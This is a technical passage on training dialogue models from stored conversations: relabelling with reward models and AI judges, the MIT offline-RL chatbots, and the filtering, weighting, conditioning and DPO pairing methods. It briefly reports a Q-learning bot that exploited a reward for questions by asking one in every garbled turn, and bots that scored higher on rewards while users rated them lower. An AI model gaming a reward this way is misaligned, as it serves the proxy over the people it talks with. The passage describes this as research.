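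A conversation log that holds only text lacks some cues to what readers preferred, and nobody can recover them afterwards. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 workers as they read responses. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

A reward model can score every response, including those that drew no reaction. A team can reuse one from an RLHF project or, as Peng and colleagues did, train one on the reactions in the logs. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark, their larger model (8 billion parameters) did worse than most of the conventional reward models they tested. It did better than all of them on a harder test in which the wrong response has the more appealing style, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the next best, possibly because real users complain about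 long, confident answers that turn out to be wrong.

An AI judge, a language model with written instructions for scoring, is the easiest scorer to adapt because a team only has to rewrite the instructions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested what such a judge misses. They planted errors in good responses, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and had a model revise each response twice, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. For the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. With ties counted as misses, the judge chose the corrected revision in 54.6% of cases when a strong model had written the revisions and 80.9% when a weaker model had.

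On real conversations the judge did worse, choosing the corrected revision in 34% and 54% of cases. Those figures are less reliable, because a prompted AI model labelled which revisions had solved the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with human annotators' labels. Still, the controlled test suggests that a judge scoring stored conversations should see the user's next message as well as the response, since a complaint in that message may identify an error the judge would otherwise miss.

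### Turning preference pairs into rewards

A stored set of comparisons records which response was chosen but gives neither response a score. The usual solution is to fit a reward model, but Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Optimal Reward Labeling* that this is not necessary. They restrict rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and look for the labels that best explain the recorded choices. The predicted probability of a choice rises with the gap between the two responses' total rewards, so the best labels make that gap as wide as possible by giving +1 to every step of the chosen response and −1 to every step of the rejected one.

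A reward model can estimate scores for unseen responses, whereas these labels cover only the responses in the dataset, so an offline RL algorithm has to be cautious about any others. The labels also discard information. A narrow win and an overwhelming one both get +1, and the better of two bad responses gets the same label as the better of two excellent ones. Averaging a response's labels over several comparisons restores some of this information. For example, if 73% of people choose B over C, B's average is 0.46 and C's is −0.46. But many preference datasets compare each pair only once.

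Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not language. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the resulting policy scored 91.9, compared with 43.1 when a reward model supplied the labels and 85.0 with the true rewards. On a hopping task, the scores in the same order were 32.0, 3.5 and 76.7. All the clips lasted 20 steps, whereas dialogue responses vary in length. If each token of a chosen response earned +1, a long response would collect more reward than a short one, so a version for dialogue would need a single label per response or a correction for length.

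### Token, response or conversation

A heart applies to one response and a satisfaction rating to a whole conversation, but the training algorithm may need a reward for each turn. The easiest solution is to give every turn the conversation's score, as *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) does when a dialogue has only one overall reward. A rude reply in an otherwise good conversation then receives a good score, and training needs many conversations for such errors to average out.

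Another option is to divide the conversation's score among its turns. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) trains a reward function so that the rewards for each utterance add up to the rating at the end. Because many divisions give the same total, the method also uses non-verbal signals recorded during the conversation to guide the split. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to infer from the transcript how much each turn contributed to the session's score, then trains a small reward model on those estimates.

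Dialogue datasets usually label each response as a whole rather than each token, and the training algorithm then assigns credit to the individual tokens.

### Putting scores on one scale

In RLHF, an error that raises all the scores for one prompt equally cancels out. A stored dataset often has only one response per prompt, so the error remains. For example, a mediocre answer to an easy question might score 3 while an excellent answer to a hard one scores only 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating the raw score of a reward model trained on comparisons as an absolute measure of quality.

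Peng and colleagues avoided the problem by training on absolute categories. They ranked users' reactions from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, with complaints about errors at 2 and engaged follow-up questions at 3. Their model estimates the probability that a response ranks above each of the first three levels, and the score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

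Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. A given score means the same thing for any prompt. On 948 held-out responses, these scores separated welcome responses from unwelcome ones better than conventional reward models did. However, the new model had an advantage because the test labels came from the same process as the training labels.

Scores can also be overconfident. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses open reward models to estimate preference probabilities for existing pairs, then corrects the estimates with half of the data. It groups pairs with similar predictions and replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its group. If responses with a predicted 95% chance of winning actually win 80% of the time, the corrected figure is 80%. Meta's heart classifier would need a similar correction before anyone could read its output as a probability, because hearts were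 about a hundred times more common in its training data than in real use.

### Checking the labels

The final check compares the scorer's labels with human labels on a sample that was not used to set up the scorer. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels signs of bias in the written reasoning of language models, uses a procedure that would also suit dialogue. Two people independently labelled the same sample. The researchers used a small part of it to choose a judge model and its prompt, and kept the rest for a final test. They dropped two kinds of label for which Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, stayed below 0.3.

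How well people agree with each other indicates how much agreement to expect from the scorer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an AI judge classified how models respond when users disagree with them. For one of the main categories, its agreement with a human expert had a kappa of 0.52, close to the 0.54 that two human experts reached with each other, so a better judge might not have helped much.

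Overall agreement can hide uneven errors. Nam and colleagues' sentiment labels matched human labels in 75% of cases overall, but in 85% for negative messages and 69% for positive ones. A scorer can also miss most of the feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o-mini labelled every user turn in full conversations and found only 35.9% of the feedback that human annotators had marked. Its successors may do better, but they would need the same kind of test to confirm it.

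*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how a human-labelled sample can also correct an average score. Suppose a judge approves 60% of stored responses, and in the sample it approves 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If q is the true share of good responses, then 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.6, so q is 50%. The correction does not identify which of the judge's labels are wrong, and the policy still trains on all of them.

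### Scoring the same conversations again

The main attraction of relabelling is that a team with a new objective can score the same conversations again, without recruiting people for new chats or having the policy write new responses. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) does this with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A Llama 3 model rated both responses in each pair against a set of safety rules, and the response with the higher average rating became the new winner. The researchers trained one reward model on the new labels and another on the crowdworkers' original choices.

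Relabelling stored conversations can extract only information they already contain. For example, a reward for making people laugh requires conversations in which someone laughed. The conversations also record each user's reaction only to the response they saw.

### The MIT chatbots

Two MIT studies established this approach for open-ended dialogue. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots online. The bots had various architectures and were trained on movie dialogue or casual Reddit conversations. Over several months, the researchers collected 14,232 pairs of a user's input and a bot's response. The collection came to 46,061 pairs for the follow-up study, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and 45,179 remained after the researchers removed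 one-character responses, profanity and invalid inputs.

They designed the rewards after the conversations had taken place. The follow-up study computed 30 candidates, some based on the bot's behaviour, some on the user's reaction and some on the similarity between the two. To measure sentiment, the researchers used a model trained to predict emojis in tweets. To measure laughter, they counted strings such as "ha" and "lol". They then checked whether each reward was higher for responses that users had voted up than for those voted down, and kept eight:

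- positive sentiment in the user's reply
- laughter in the user's reply
- overlap in wording between user and bot
- similarity in meaning between user and bot
- questions from the bot
- positive sentiment from the bot
- little repetition within an utterance
- little repetition across the conversation

Conversation length failed this check, although the first study had included it in the reward. The researchers chose the reward weights by hand after trying three sets and chatting with the resulting bots.

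Training used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. The state s is the conversation so far, and the action a is the next token. For each stored step, the update moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over all possible next tokens a′, and γ (0.5 in both studies) reduces the weight of later rewards. At the end of a response, the next state includes the user's stored reply, so the value of a good reaction can flow back to the tokens that led to it.

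The vocabulary had 20,000 tokens, but the data included outcomes for only a few of them in any given context. The estimates for the rest were partly guesses. Taking the maximum favours guesses that are too high, and offline training cannot check them by trying those tokens. The researchers added two safeguards against this.

The first was a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the pretrained language model p. Training maximised

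E[r]/c − KL(π ‖ p)

Multiplying this by c gives the penalised objective of RLHF with β = c, and both studies set c to 2. The penalty discouraged the policy from exploiting the reward, as in RLHF, and kept it to realistic language, which the data were more likely to cover. A variant called Ψ-learning also replaced the maximum with a softer average that is less sensitive to a single high estimate.

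The second safeguard made the estimates of future reward pessimistic. The researchers ran the network that produces these estimates five times, using dropout to switch off a different random part of it each time, and took the lowest result. For a familiar token, the five estimates might be 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, with a minimum of 0.9. For an unfamiliar one, they might be 3.0, 0.2, 2.5, 1.8 and 0.4. The second token has the higher average, but its minimum is 0.2, so the algorithm ranks the first token higher.

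In the follow-up study, 80 Mechanical Turk workers talked to the bots for at least six turns each and rated them from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. For comparison, the researchers adapted an existing offline method called DBCQ. It samples likely tokens from the language model and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

| Bot | Diversity | Total of the five ratings | Positive reactions from users (standardised) |
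|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before RL | 4.05 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.25 |
| DBCQ | 3.22 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic minimum only | 1.60 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Plain batch Q-learning | 1.15 | 8.70 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty made the largest difference. The bot trained with plain Q-learning exploited the reward for questions by including one in every turn, in long, garbled sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The bots trained with a KL penalty produced more plausible, cheerful language and, as a group, received significantly better ratings than those trained with the other offline methods.

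People still preferred the language model as it was before RL training. The bots trained with a KL penalty drew more positive reactions from users, as the rewards were designed to encourage, but received lower ratings. The first study found the same pattern but mentioned it only in a footnote. The follow-up's appendix repeats the first study's ratings and adds the missing baseline, which scored 18.59, compared with 14.67 for the best offline bot listed.

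The researchers suggest that the dataset was too small and that the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. The ratings fit this explanation, since diversity fell more than any other score. When the researchers trained separate bots on the same data with one reward each, the bot trained to avoid repetition had the highest total, 15.48. But they did not test the explanation with a larger dataset, and they concede that their rewards probably left out much of what makes a good conversation.

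They also concluded that votes were too sparse to train on well. Users were told to vote but seldom did, and the bot trained on votes attracted no more upvotes than the others. The ratings are less clear. In the first study, the vote-trained bot scored 13.00 and the one trained on user sentiment scored 15.40, but in the follow-up they scored almost the same, 14.53 and 14.40. The scarcity of votes also weakens the check used to select the eight rewards, because that check relied on the same votes.

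These results are weak evidence of how well relabelling would work on a present-day assistant. The bots were recurrent networks with 76.6 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of a small current model, and the untuned one scored only 2.65 out of 7 for quality. A modern reward model or AI judge scores responses much better than a count of laughs does, and with a modern language model, the KL penalty would keep the policy close to a much stronger starting point. Neither study trained a bot with RLHF on fresh responses, so they can't show which route is better. They do show two problems that a larger model doesn't automatically solve. Offline value estimates can be badly wrong for responses that the data don't cover, and a policy can score higher on the chosen reward while people like it less.

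## Training on the scored conversations

A team that treats each scored response as a single action can use the scores to train the policy in four main ways. Filtering trains the model to imitate only the responses that scored well. Weighting trains it to imitate all of them, but the better ones more strongly. Conditioning puts each response's score in the prompt during training, so that the team can later prompt the model for a high-scoring response. Pairing turns the scores into preferences and trains the model on them with DPO. All four use losses much like that of SFT and need neither PPO's critic nor its repeated sampling. The Q-learning behind the MIT chatbots differs because it also estimates the rewards of later turns.

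In the three-response example, the store holds four copies of B, with a reward of 1, and six copies of C, with a reward of 0. A model that imitated them perfectly would have an expected reward of 0.4, half the current model's 0.8. The table below also assumes a perfect fit for each method. Real training starts from an existing model and stops long before a perfect fit, so A would keep some of its probability, but the calculation shows the result each method moves toward.

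| Method | Treatment of low-scoring responses | What the loss ignores | Expected reward in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (reward of at least 1) | Discards them | Differences among the responses it keeps | 1.0 |
| Weighting (β = 1) | Imitates them weakly | The current model's own probabilities | 0.64 |
| Conditioning | Imitates them under a low score | Whether the data contain the score requested later | 1.0 for a requested score of 1, undetermined for 2 |
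| Pairing | Makes them less probable than their partners | The size of the gap between two scores | Undetermined, because A can rise or fall |

### Filtering

The loss for a stored response y to a prompt x is

−log π(y | x) if r(x, y) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

where t is a threshold that the team chooses. This is SFT on a smaller dataset. With a threshold of 1, only the four copies of B remain, and a model that fits them perfectly always gives B. Its expected reward of 1.0 beats the current model's 0.8 because it no longer gives C. It has also lost A, the best response, which the current model gives one time in ten.

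A response just above the threshold counts as much as the best one in the dataset, and the model learns nothing from responses below the threshold. Discarding those responses does little harm if the model fits the remaining data perfectly, since it then gives them no probability, but it matters more with ordinary amounts of training. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* points out that filtering makes good tokens more probable but does not necessarily make bad ones less probable. A poor reply that shares most of its wording with a good one can even become more probable along with it.

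The threshold needs tuning. In the same experiments, which rewarded replies for being close in meaning to the human one, a threshold of 0 kept all the replies, including the model's own poor ones. The strictest possible threshold kept only the human replies, which the model had already learned to imitate, so training on them barely improved it. An intermediate threshold gave the best results.

A single score threshold for the whole dataset also favours easy prompts, on which even a mediocre answer may score well. Ranking the responses to each prompt separately avoids this, but it requires several responses per prompt.

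A team can also repeat the procedure with new data. In ReST (reinforced self-training), a method from 2023, the team generates a dataset with the current model, trains the model on the responses that score well, and later generates another dataset. Response A could then enter the data, because the current model sometimes gives it, but the team would no longer be working from a fixed set of old conversations.

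### Weighting

Weighting keeps every response and multiplies its imitation loss by a number that grows with its reward:

−exp(r(x, y)/β) · log π(y | x)

This has the same effect as changing the number of copies in the store. With β = 1, each B counts as e, or about 2.72, copies and each C as one. The four Bs have a total weight of 10.87 and the six Cs a total weight of 6. A model that fits these weights perfectly gives B a probability of 10.87/16.87, or 0.64, and C the remaining 0.36. Its expected reward is 0.64, better than the older bot's 0.4 but worse than the current model's 0.8.

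A smaller β makes the weights less equal:

| β | Weight of one B relative to one C | Probability of B, which equals the expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.97 |

The resulting model outperforms the current model only when β is below about 0.56. As β approaches zero, weighting approaches keeping only the best stored response, and the expected reward approaches 1.0. No value of β produces A, because the stored data contains no copies of A to weight.

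The formula is the same as for the regularised optimum of RLHF, with the older bot in place of the reference model. If the current model had written a large set of responses instead, the same weights with β = 1 would have led to an expected reward of 1.16. The scores and the loss would be identical, so the difference between 0.64 and 1.16 comes entirely from which model wrote the responses. *DRIFT* (2026) builds on this equivalence for multi-turn conversations. A fixed reference policy generates the conversations once, and the model then trains on them with weights based on their rewards. In the paper's tests, this matched or beat multi-turn RL baselines while using training resources closer to those of SFT.

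The choice of β can also decide whether weighting does anything useful. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared filtering, weighting and conditioning on the same 100,000 or so responses, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The model itself had written a third of the responses, and the rest came from existing datasets. GPT-4 then rated each trained model's answers from 1 to 10:

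| Training | Average rating |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.05 |
| Weighting | 5.62 |
| Conditioning | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.02 |

Weighting did worse than no further training. The researchers standardised the rewards, so most lay between −2.5 and 2.5, and set β to 5. A response near the top of that range therefore counted only about 2.7 times as much as one near the bottom. Training with such similar weights is close to plain imitation of a mixed-quality dataset. The researchers also suggest that filtering and weighting needed more tuning, so the result is weak evidence against weighting in general.

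The evaluation may also have favoured longer answers. One test question asked whether job creation or technological progress should take priority, and the model trained with weighting answered only "Technological progress". In a separate ranking, human reviewers considered richness of content, clarity and friendliness, but not truthfulness.

### Weighting by an advantage

A reward can be high because the response was good or because the prompt was easy. Subtracting an estimate of the model's usual reward on that prompt removes much of the effect of the prompt's difficulty. The result is an advantage, as in PPO, but for a stored response. For example, if the model's usual reward is 3.5 on an easy question and 0.2 on a hard one, a mediocre answer that scores 3 on the easy question has an advantage of −0.5, and an excellent answer that scores 1 on the hard question has an advantage of 0.8.

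Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, used this idea in a method called A-LoL. They first trained a reference model on the stored responses by imitation. They then added a small network that predicts, for each prompt, the reward the reference model would earn. Training uses the loss gradient

−A(x, y) · w · ∇log π(y | x)

where A is the advantage and w is the ratio of the response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference model. As in PPO, clipping keeps w within a narrow band.

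The method discards every response with a negative advantage. In the example, a reference model that imitates the older bot has an expected reward of 0.4, so B's advantage is 0.6 and C's is −0.4. Only B remains, just as with a threshold of 1. A-LoL therefore combines filtering, with a separate threshold for each prompt, and weighting of the responses that pass. Baheti and colleagues show that ordinary SFT, filtering and reward weighting are all special cases of A-LoL's reward-based form. On a benchmark for helpful and harmless assistants, their 7-billion-parameter models received about as much reward as those trained with DPO. Human judges rated the A-LoL models the most helpful and safe of those compared.

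Giving the bad responses a negative weight, instead of discarding them, could teach the model to avoid them. With stored data, though, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the bad response C approaches zero, so training continues to lower that probability even after the policy has stopped giving C. With responses freshly sampled from the policy, C would disappear from the batches and training would stop pushing its probability down.

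Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied how strongly training should penalise bad responses. They weight each response by r − V, where r is its reward and V is an adjustable baseline. Lowering V puts more emphasis on good responses, and raising it penalises bad ones more heavily. They prove that training improves the policy when V is no higher than the expected reward. They conclude that updates on the policy's own responses can safely use both good and bad ones, while updates on other responses work better when they rely more on good ones. Their tests on language models used reasoning tasks, so the best balance for dialogue may differ.

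### Conditioning

Instead of changing how much a response counts, conditioning changes what the model is asked to predict. Each stored response stays in the training set, with its score in the prompt:

−log π(y | x, r)

Training on low-scoring responses does no direct harm, because the model learns to give them only when the prompt contains a low score. When the model is in use, the prompt always includes a high score.

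In the example, the model learns to give B for a score of 1 and C for a score of 0. Asking for 1 gives an expected reward of 1.0, the same as filtering. None of the ten responses to this prompt scores 2, so even a model that fits them perfectly could respond to a request for 2 with A, B or nonsense. Ideally, other prompts in the dataset have responses that score 2, and the model learns from them what such a response is like.

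Hu and colleagues relied on this kind of extrapolation. Most of their scores were between −2.5 and 2.5, but they requested 5.0 in their evaluation and found it worked better than a more typical score. For a question about time management, a requested score of 5 produced a list of practical steps. A score of 0 produced only a question about what the user needed to do, and −5 produced an unrelated programming task. The model had evidently learned how responses differ from worse to better, and could extend that pattern at least a little beyond most of its data. How far this works depends on the dataset and the scorer, so a team has to test several requested scores.

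The method adapts the Decision Transformer, an older control technique in which a network predicts actions from a situation and a desired total reward. SteerLM, another 2023 method, replaced the single score with several attributes that users could set, such as humour and toxicity. A developer can ask for a helpful answer with little humour, for example, without training a separate model for each combination of settings.

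*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* compared conditioning with filtering on customer-service conversations. The base model's reply was close enough in meaning to the human reply in 27.6% of cases. With a fifth of the training data, filtering raised this to 28.1% and conditioning to 29.9%. With four-fifths, filtering reached 30.7% and conditioning 32.1%. For a larger model trained on the same four-fifths, the two methods were almost equal, at 33.1% and 33.4%. These results fit the explanation that conditioning helps most when data are scarce, because filtering discards some of the data. However, even the larger model had only 355 million parameters, and the score measures similarity to a particular human reply rather than quality.

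Conditioning can also use new responses. Quark, a 2022 method, regularly collects responses from the current policy, scores them and continues conditional training on the enlarged set. In the customer-service experiments, a version that collected new data in every pass initially did about as well as training on fixed data, but outperformed it by the fifth pass. The benefit probably depends on how many good responses the original dataset contains.

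### Pairing

The fourth method needs at least two stored responses to the same prompt. The higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the other becomes the rejected one. The model trains on the same loss as in online DPO, −log σ(implied gap), but the pairs stay fixed. The implied gap is β times the amount by which the chosen response's log-probability has grown relative to the rejected one's since training began.

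In the example, every B beats every C, which gives 24 identical pairs. Suppose the current model is the reference and β is 1. Before training, the implied gap is 0, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of B from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers that of C from 0.3 to 0.1, the gap becomes log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.1/0.3), or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. The gradient on each log-probability has magnitude β(1 − σ(gap)), so it falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

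The push becomes weaker but never reaches zero, because C never wins. If the labels came from people who chose B over C 73% of the time, training would settle at an implied gap of about 1. Turning scores into a winner and a loser removes this stopping point. With a smaller β, the policy's probabilities must change more to produce the same gap. With β = 0.1, moving the probabilities of B and C from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.1 would create a gap of only 0.14.

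Pairing has an advantage over filtering and weighting when scores are hard to compare between prompts. As in RLHF, an error that shifts all the scores for one prompt equally cancels out. But the loss ignores the size of the difference, so scores of 9 and 8 lead to the same training pair as scores of 9 and 1. The pair also doesn't determine A's probability, because A doesn't appear in the loss.

Many conversation logs contain only one response to each prompt, so they provide no pairs to compare. A team can have a model write a second response and score it, but generating it takes extra compute, and the comparison depends partly on which model wrote it. Filtering, weighting and conditioning can all work with single responses.

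### Training each pair for two goals

Zhang and colleagues combined pairing with conditioning so that DPO could use the scores as well as the order. Their method, described in the earlier example of responses that scored 9 and 8, turns each pair into two, one where the prompt requests the higher score and one where it requests the lower score and the preference is reversed. When the model is used, the prompt requests a 10. This is meant to stop the model from unlearning a response that is nearly as good as the preferred one. A one-point difference may also be noise, in which case people might on average prefer the rejected response.

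A second example shows the opposite mistake, in which a poor response becomes more likely because it beat a worse one. Three responses score 9, 1 and 0, and the dataset holds two pairs, one where 9 beats 0 and one where 1 beats 0. Ordinary DPO doesn't determine how the model divides probability between the two winners, so the model could learn to give the response that scored 1 as often as the one that scored 9. When the prompt includes the requested score, the model can learn to tell them apart.

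The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses from 1 to 10. They trained five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, once on the original pairs and once on the relabelled ones. One of them, SPPO, was a version of Gemma already trained on UltraFeedback. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto benchmarks, a strong language model judges the answers. The AlpacaEval figures below are win rates adjusted for length.

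| Starting model | AlpacaEval: start | After DPO | After relabelled DPO | Arena-Hard: start | After DPO | After relabelled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| SPPO | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 49.0 |

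The relabelled data gave the best result for every model on both benchmarks. In several cases, ordinary DPO made the model worse than before training. The improvement was particularly large for SPPO, which got worse after a further round of ordinary DPO on familiar data but improved after a round on the relabelled version.

Because relabelling doubles the number of pairs, the researchers also tried it on only half of the prompts, which gave as many pairs as the original dataset but half as many different responses. Qwen2 then scored 29.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 21.5 for the full original data and 31.2 for the full relabelled data, so about five-sixths of the gain remained. Gemma scored 53.1, compared with 50.7 and 59.3, so less than a third remained. The size of the dataset therefore cannot explain the whole gain, but for Gemma the number of different prompts and responses clearly mattered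 too.

The request for a score of 10 appears to explain only part of the improvement. When the researchers added that request to the prompt for the Qwen2 model trained with ordinary DPO, its score rose from 21.5 to 24.4, still far below the 31.2 of the model trained on relabelled data. The relabelled model's score also fell as intended when the prompt asked for a lower score, to 28.7 for an 8 and 25.6 for a 6.

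Relabelling reduced the problem that motivated it. On held-out data, ordinary DPO substantially lowered the log-probability of rejected responses that had scored 5 or more, while relabelling lowered it only slightly compared with the starting model. Teaching a model to write bad answers on request seems to add little. When the researchers left out low-scoring rejected responses as goals, Qwen2 scored 31.8, slightly higher than with the full method. Leaving out the high-scoring ones instead reduced its score to 29.4.

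The value of the reversed pairs also depends on the scorer. The researchers repeated the experiment on responses that Llama 3 8B wrote. With labels from a small, weak reward model, ordinary DPO reached 41.8. Adding a requested score without reversing any pairs raised this to 44.7, and including the reversed pairs raised it to 48.2. A mistaken label does less damage when the model also learns to produce the response labelled worse. With a much stronger reward model, adding the score alone raised the result from 42.3 to 48.7.

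The method also works with datasets that record only winners and losers. The researchers trained Qwen2 with ordinary DPO, used the change in each response's log-probability as its score, and then trained the original model again on pairs relabelled with those scores. Compared with the model trained on GPT-4's scores, the resulting model did slightly better on AlpacaEval (32.6 against 31.2) and slightly worse on Arena-Hard (28.3 against 30.1).

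The gains may be smaller in practice. GPT-4 scored the training data, and models of the same kind judged the benchmarks, so some of the improvement may reflect how such models score answers. On six academic benchmarks, relabelling raised the average score over ordinary DPO by 0.5 to 0.9 points for four of the models and lowered it by 0.3 for Mistral. The effect on later turns of a conversation is also less clear. MT-Bench scores a first answer and a follow-up separately, and for every model except SPPO, the follow-up score differed by no more than 0.12 out of 10 between the two kinds of DPO.

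Zhang and colleagues also prove that a version of their method with an added imitation term approaches the best policy as the dataset grows, with the shortfall shrinking in proportion to 1/√N for N pairs. However, the proof assumes that the data adequately cover what the best policy would do, which they do not in the three-response example. Relabelling the B–C pairs teaches the model to give B when asked for a score of 1 and C when asked for a score of 0, but the model has still not been trained on a request for a score of 2.

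### Reward-weighted training on clarifying questions

A user's first message is often too vague for a good answer, and a model trained only on final answers has little reason to ask what the user meant. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, applied weighting to short conversations in which a model could ask questions before answering. Their method, Refit, multiplies the imitation loss by the reward itself instead of its exponential:

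−r · Σ log π(aₜ | everything before turn t)

The sum covers the model's own turns, a₁ to aₙ, and each of them receives the reward of the whole conversation.

Minimizing this loss raises a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward, provided rewards are never negative. If π₀ is the policy that wrote the stored conversations, the expected reward of a new policy π is the average of r · u over those conversations, where u is the ratio of a conversation's probability under π to its probability under π₀. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u, the average of r · (1 + log u) can't exceed that expected reward. The only part of this bound that changes with π is the average of r · log π, which Refit increases.

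In the three-response example, the older bot's expected reward and its bound are both 0.4. For a policy that always gives B, the bound is 0.4 × (1 + log(1/0.4)), or 0.77, while the true value is 1.0. Any policy with a bound above 0.4 is certain to be better than the older bot, but it may still be worse than the current model, because the guarantee is always relative to the policy that wrote the data. In the experiments, the researchers wanted to improve the same model that wrote the data, so this was the relevant comparison.

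A team can weight examples by plain rewards even when training a closed model that accepts only ordinary SFT data. For example, it can include an example with a reward of 1.3 once with a probability of 70% and twice with a probability of 30%, which gives an average weight of 1.3. But the method is sensitive to the range of the scores. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, the best conversation counts at most about 11% more than the worst.

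The researchers therefore tested a second version, Swift, which standardises the rewards of several conversations about the same task. Rewards of 9, 9.5 and 10 become −1, 0 and 1, so the model moves away from the worst conversation and towards the best. The lower bound no longer holds when some rewards are negative, although the researchers limit the size of the error.

The training data covered six datasets, with 500 tasks created for each. Llama 3.1 8B played the assistant and completed each three-step conversation three times at different temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choices are). GPT-4o graded the conversations for accuracy, reasoning, completeness, teaching value and confidence, and its overall grade served as the reward. All the training methods used the same stored conversations.

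In most of the tests, a scripted teacher asked the assistant to solve a problem, then to think more deeply, then to give a final answer, with no clarifying questions. Swift had the highest accuracy in 7 of these 12 tests. On science questions without a separate thinking stage, for example, it reached 95%, compared with 90% for filtering for the best conversation, 75% for a version of DPO that compared alternatives at each step, and 65% for the untrained model. But filtering was slightly ahead of Swift on one set of school science questions, and the DPO version was about twice as accurate as either on mathematics tutoring, where all the methods did badly.

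Clarifying questions came up in only two tests. The prompts encouraged the assistant to ask the teacher for information, and the teacher's side of the conversation came from a second copy of Llama and some scripted text.

| Training | OpenBookQA: accuracy | OpenBookQA: GPT-4o grade | SciQA: accuracy | SciQA: GPT-4o grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.89 | 6% | 5.47 |
| Refit | 28% | 4.55 | 24% | 5.03 |
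| Swift | 24% | 4.67 | 26% | 4.63 |
| Filtering, with distillation | 10% | 4.11 | 14% | 4.01 |
| DPO at each step | 20% | 4.27 | 8% | 4.70 |

Both weighted methods improved accuracy more than filtering or DPO did. But the untrained model had the highest overall GPT-4o grade on both datasets, even though that grade was the reward training was supposed to increase. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their methods' grades as comparable to those of the best alternatives. The reported standard errors, about 6 percentage points for Refit and Swift, imply that each test used only around 50 questions, so the difference between 28% and 20% on OpenBookQA could easily be chance.

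The accuracy figures may not show that the model learned to ask better questions either. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The untrained model scored 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the expected form, and training may mainly have corrected that. Swift answered 68% of OpenBookQA questions correctly in the scripted tests with a thinking stage, where the assistant didn't ask questions. Exam questions like these are usually complete already, so there is little to clarify. A better test would use vague requests from real users and ask them whether the questions had helped, but the study had no human evaluation.

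## Errors from learning on another model's responses

A model trained on stored responses learns from another model's choices. In the three-response example, the older bot never gave response A, so no weighting of its ten responses could teach the new model to give it. This problem is called missing coverage, which means that the data lack responses a good policy would give. Two other problems are easy to confuse with it. Extrapolation error occurs when training relies on a confident but wrong estimate of the value of a response outside the data. Mismatch develops because the stored responses stay fixed while the policy changes, so more and more of the training is on responses the policy no longer gives.

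### Telling the faults apart

Coverage can be measured by dividing each response's probability under the policy that training aims for by its probability under the policy that wrote the data, then taking the largest result. With β = 1, the best regularised policy in the example gives A with probability 0.277. The current model gives A with probability 0.1, so the largest ratio is 2.77, and its responses cover the target well. If the older bot gave A once in 1,000 replies, the ratio would be 277, and a team would need a large archive to find even a few copies. The bot actually never gives A, so the ratio is infinite. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses a related measure, based on features that responses share, which never exceeds this ratio and can be much smaller.

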